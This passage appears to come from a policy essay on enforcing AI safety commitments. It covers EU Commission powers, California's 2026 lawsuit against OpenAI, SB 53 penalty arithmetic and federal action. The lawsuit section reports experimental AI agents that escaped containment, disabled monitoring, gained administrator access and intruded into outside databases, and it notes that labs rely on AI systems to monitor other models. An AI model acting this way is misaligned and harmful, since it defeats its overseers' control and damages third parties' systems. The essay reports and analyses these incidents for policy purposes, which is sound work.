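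Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts it chooses, with access that may extend to source code. It can also order a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act or these orders. No fine or withdrawal order against a frontier developer appears to have become public by early December. Models on the market before August 2025, such as Claude Opus 4, have until August 2027 to comply.

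These powers would solve several problems that METR and other evaluators face, because an evaluator with the Commission's authority doesn't need the company's goodwill. But they also leave the decision to one public body, which needs staff who understand the most capable models and must be willing to confront American companies. The power to appoint experts would help little if the few qualified experts rely on the same companies for access to other models.

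### California's case against OpenAI

The California Attorney General sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The title page of the complaint lists two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one under its public nuisance statute. Neither claim is brought under SB 53, although the case concerns the kind of conduct that SB 53 is meant to prevent.

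The state's first claim is that OpenAI misled people. OpenAI had described robust monitoring, research environments strong enough to contain its models, and experiments under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed protections from its models during experiments and ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes. As part of the same claim, it alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The introduction to the complaint doesn't name the policies, so it is unclear whether the state means the Preparedness Framework or other rules. In either case, the state can win on deception without proving that OpenAI broke its own policies.

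A court could accept the nuisance claim even if OpenAI had kept every promise in its framework. Under California law, a public nuisance is something that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. In its press release *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office adds that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. To decide the claim, the judge would have to conduct something close to an adequacy review without a technical standard as a guide.

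### Eighty incidents, and the evidence for them

The complaint describes intrusions into code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. It also describes an attack in which swarms of experimental agents gained administrator access to critical systems at OpenAI itself.

Bonta has been imprecise about OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes his statement that the attack was "only one of 80 known incidents". His office also called it one of at least 80 "cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). But as IBTimes UK points out, OpenAI reported losses of control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that reaches the internet and does nothing harmful has escaped control without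 attacking anybody. The count is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's containment often failed, but it doesn't show how often anyone outside the company was harmed.

Most of the evidence the state has described comes from OpenAI. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cites an OpenAI research report finding that more capable models are harder to supervise, as well as the company's disclosure that agents had disabled monitoring. The complaint quotes current and former employees on the risk of losing control of AI. It also notes that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which supports the argument that the company could have foreseen this one.

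The complaint's introduction mentions that third parties have identified some of the attacks, but it names no outside evaluator. The state alleges that about 700 agents took part, a figure that investigators from METR and Redwood had published in August, so their work may have contributed indirectly to the complaint. OpenAI has used their work more openly. According to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded to the lawsuit partly by pointing out that the company had commissioned and published an independent report. An evaluator's report can therefore serve as evidence of the company's openness, even if the findings are unflattering. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) also reports that METR and other evaluation nonprofits have testified to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models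 they test.

California served its subpoena for OpenAI's records at the end of September, while also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI handed over mostly public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages to people outside the company. If the case goes ahead, the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce more, and OpenAI can ask the judge to keep its secrets out of the public record. The Los Angeles Times reports that the office has also asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, so employees may become a source.

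OpenAI's complaint that the state has singled it out for an industry-wide problem may be fair, but it doesn't rebut either claim. Other companies' failures don't make OpenAI's assurances accurate, and they could even help the state's nuisance claim because they suggest that the danger was well known.

States besides California are also involved. A coalition of 15 states wrote to Sam Altman after the attack to demand transparency (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The states wrote that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law", including consumer protection and data privacy laws (City & State PA, 2026). Florida had sued OpenAI in June, arguing that the company released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe.

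The filing is still the latest public step in California's case. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta discussed the suit again in a newsletter on 22 November. No court appears to have ruled on any part of it by early December.

### What it costs to break a promise

Only the attorney general can sue to collect a penalty under SB 53. The table compares SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation with the EU's maximum for a company that earns $20 billion in revenue a year (about $55 million a day).

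| | SB 53, one violation | EU, 3% of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $600 million |
| Share of annual revenue | 0.005% | 3% |
| Time the company needs to earn it | 26 minutes | 11 days |

Whether such a penalty changes a decision depends on what the company gains by breaking the promise. Suppose its framework requires a new model to wait until a safeguard is ready, and the model would add 5% to revenue. Each day of waiting then costs the company about $2.7 million. If it expects a 10% chance of paying the maximum penalty, the expected cost of releasing the model early is a tenth of that maximum. The penalty outweighs the gain only for delays shorter than

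(0.1 × penalty) ÷ $2.7 million a day

This comes to about 22 days for the EU's $600 million and less than an hour for SB 53's $1 million. Even if the company were certain to pay the full $1 million, waiting longer than about nine hours would cost it more than that.

This leaves out reputation, the harm an unsafe model might cause, and the chance of further lawsuits. It also assumes that SB 53 treats an early release as one violation, but the law doesn't specify how to count violations. If a company skipped a required safeguard for 100 days and a court treated each day as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would rise to $100 million.

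The penalty in the OpenAI suit also depends on how the court counts violations. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 losses of control against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it instead counted each customer who relied on a misleading assurance, a million customers would mean a penalty of $2.5 billion for each defendant.

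The orders the state wants may therefore matter more than the penalties. Besides giving up profits, OpenAI would have to return money or property it acquired through unfair competition. According to Engadget, the suit would also force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. A company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but if it ignores an injunction, it is in contempt of court and faces further sanctions. OpenAI can rewrite its own framework, but if a judge ordered continuous monitoring of every test that uses hacking tools, it would need the court's permission to do less.

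A court may take years to issue an injunction, and by then the order may describe models and methods that OpenAI no longer uses. The judge would also need someone to verify compliance. A court can appoint an outside monitor, and the company could not revoke the monitor's access as it can with embedded evaluators.

SB 53's penalty section provides only for monetary penalties, but the law leaves other remedies in place. Because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices, the state could try to present a breach of SB 53 as one and ask for an injunction. An injunction would give a company's published framework more force than the $1 million limit on penalties suggests.

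### Federal action

Federal law has added little so far. In September 2026 an official of the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive business practices, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. The inquiry could lead to enforceable orders if the agency finds that a company misrepresented its safeguards. The White House accord that six companies signed that month cannot be enforced in court. A signatory that dropped its promised outside auditor would face criticism, and possibly a deception claim if it kept telling customers it had one.

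Congress is considering a comprehensive AI bill but has not passed it, even though OpenAI and Anthropic support it (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). A federal law could give every state the same minimum rules, but it could also weaken existing ones. If it overrode SB 53 without itself requiring developers to follow their frameworks, it would remove the clearest legal basis for a compliance claim in the United States.

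### Why promise anything specific?

A law that punishes companies for breaking promises gives them a reason to make vague ones. Suppose one company promises to test its models every three months but tests only twice in a year. Another promises to test "as appropriate" and tests once. Under SB 53, the first company has missed two tests and may owe up to $2 million, while the second owes nothing even though it tested less.

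The law on misleading statements could also lead companies to publish fewer assurances and warnings. California is using OpenAI's assurances about monitoring as evidence of deception, and its warnings about cyberattacks as evidence that it could have foreseen the danger. SB 53 limits this effect by requiring some disclosures, but the required summaries can be general.

A statute could require each framework to state its thresholds in testable terms, name the person who can stop a release, and set a deadline for each recurring test. A company could then no longer gain by leaving these out. The EU's Code does part of this with its measurable tiers. But lawmakers may write the wrong test into law. Researchers already disagree about how to measure a model's time horizon, and a threshold in a statute is harder to correct than one in a company document. Rules about form, such as requiring a number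 and a deadline without prescribing which number, would stay useful longer. They would also let a company choose a number that is easy to meet, so somebody would still have to judge whether it was good enough.

Audits deal with vagueness more flexibly. An auditor could be told to list every clause too unclear to check, as Homewood and colleagues recommend for compliance reviews, and to publish the list. If a company wrote "as appropriate", the auditor would record a finding against that clause instead of passing it automatically. A law could also require the company to define the clause before the next audit. This would work only if the auditor did not depend on the company's approval.

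Lighter penalties for breaches that a company reports itself would also help. SB 53 already ties the penalty to the severity of the violation, and regulators could treat a missed deadline that a company disclosed and corrected as minor. They could reserve the largest penalties for companies that hid a missing safeguard. A company that made a precise promise would then risk less if it broke the promise and disclosed the breach.

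Under nuisance law, by contrast, a company cannot reduce its risk of liability by promising less. If California wins its nuisance claim, a developer with a one-page framework would have the same duty not to endanger the public as one with a detailed plan. A detailed plan might then protect the developer, which could use it to show the court what precautions it had taken. But companies would learn what the duty required only through a series of judgments, each of which would probably follow an incident.
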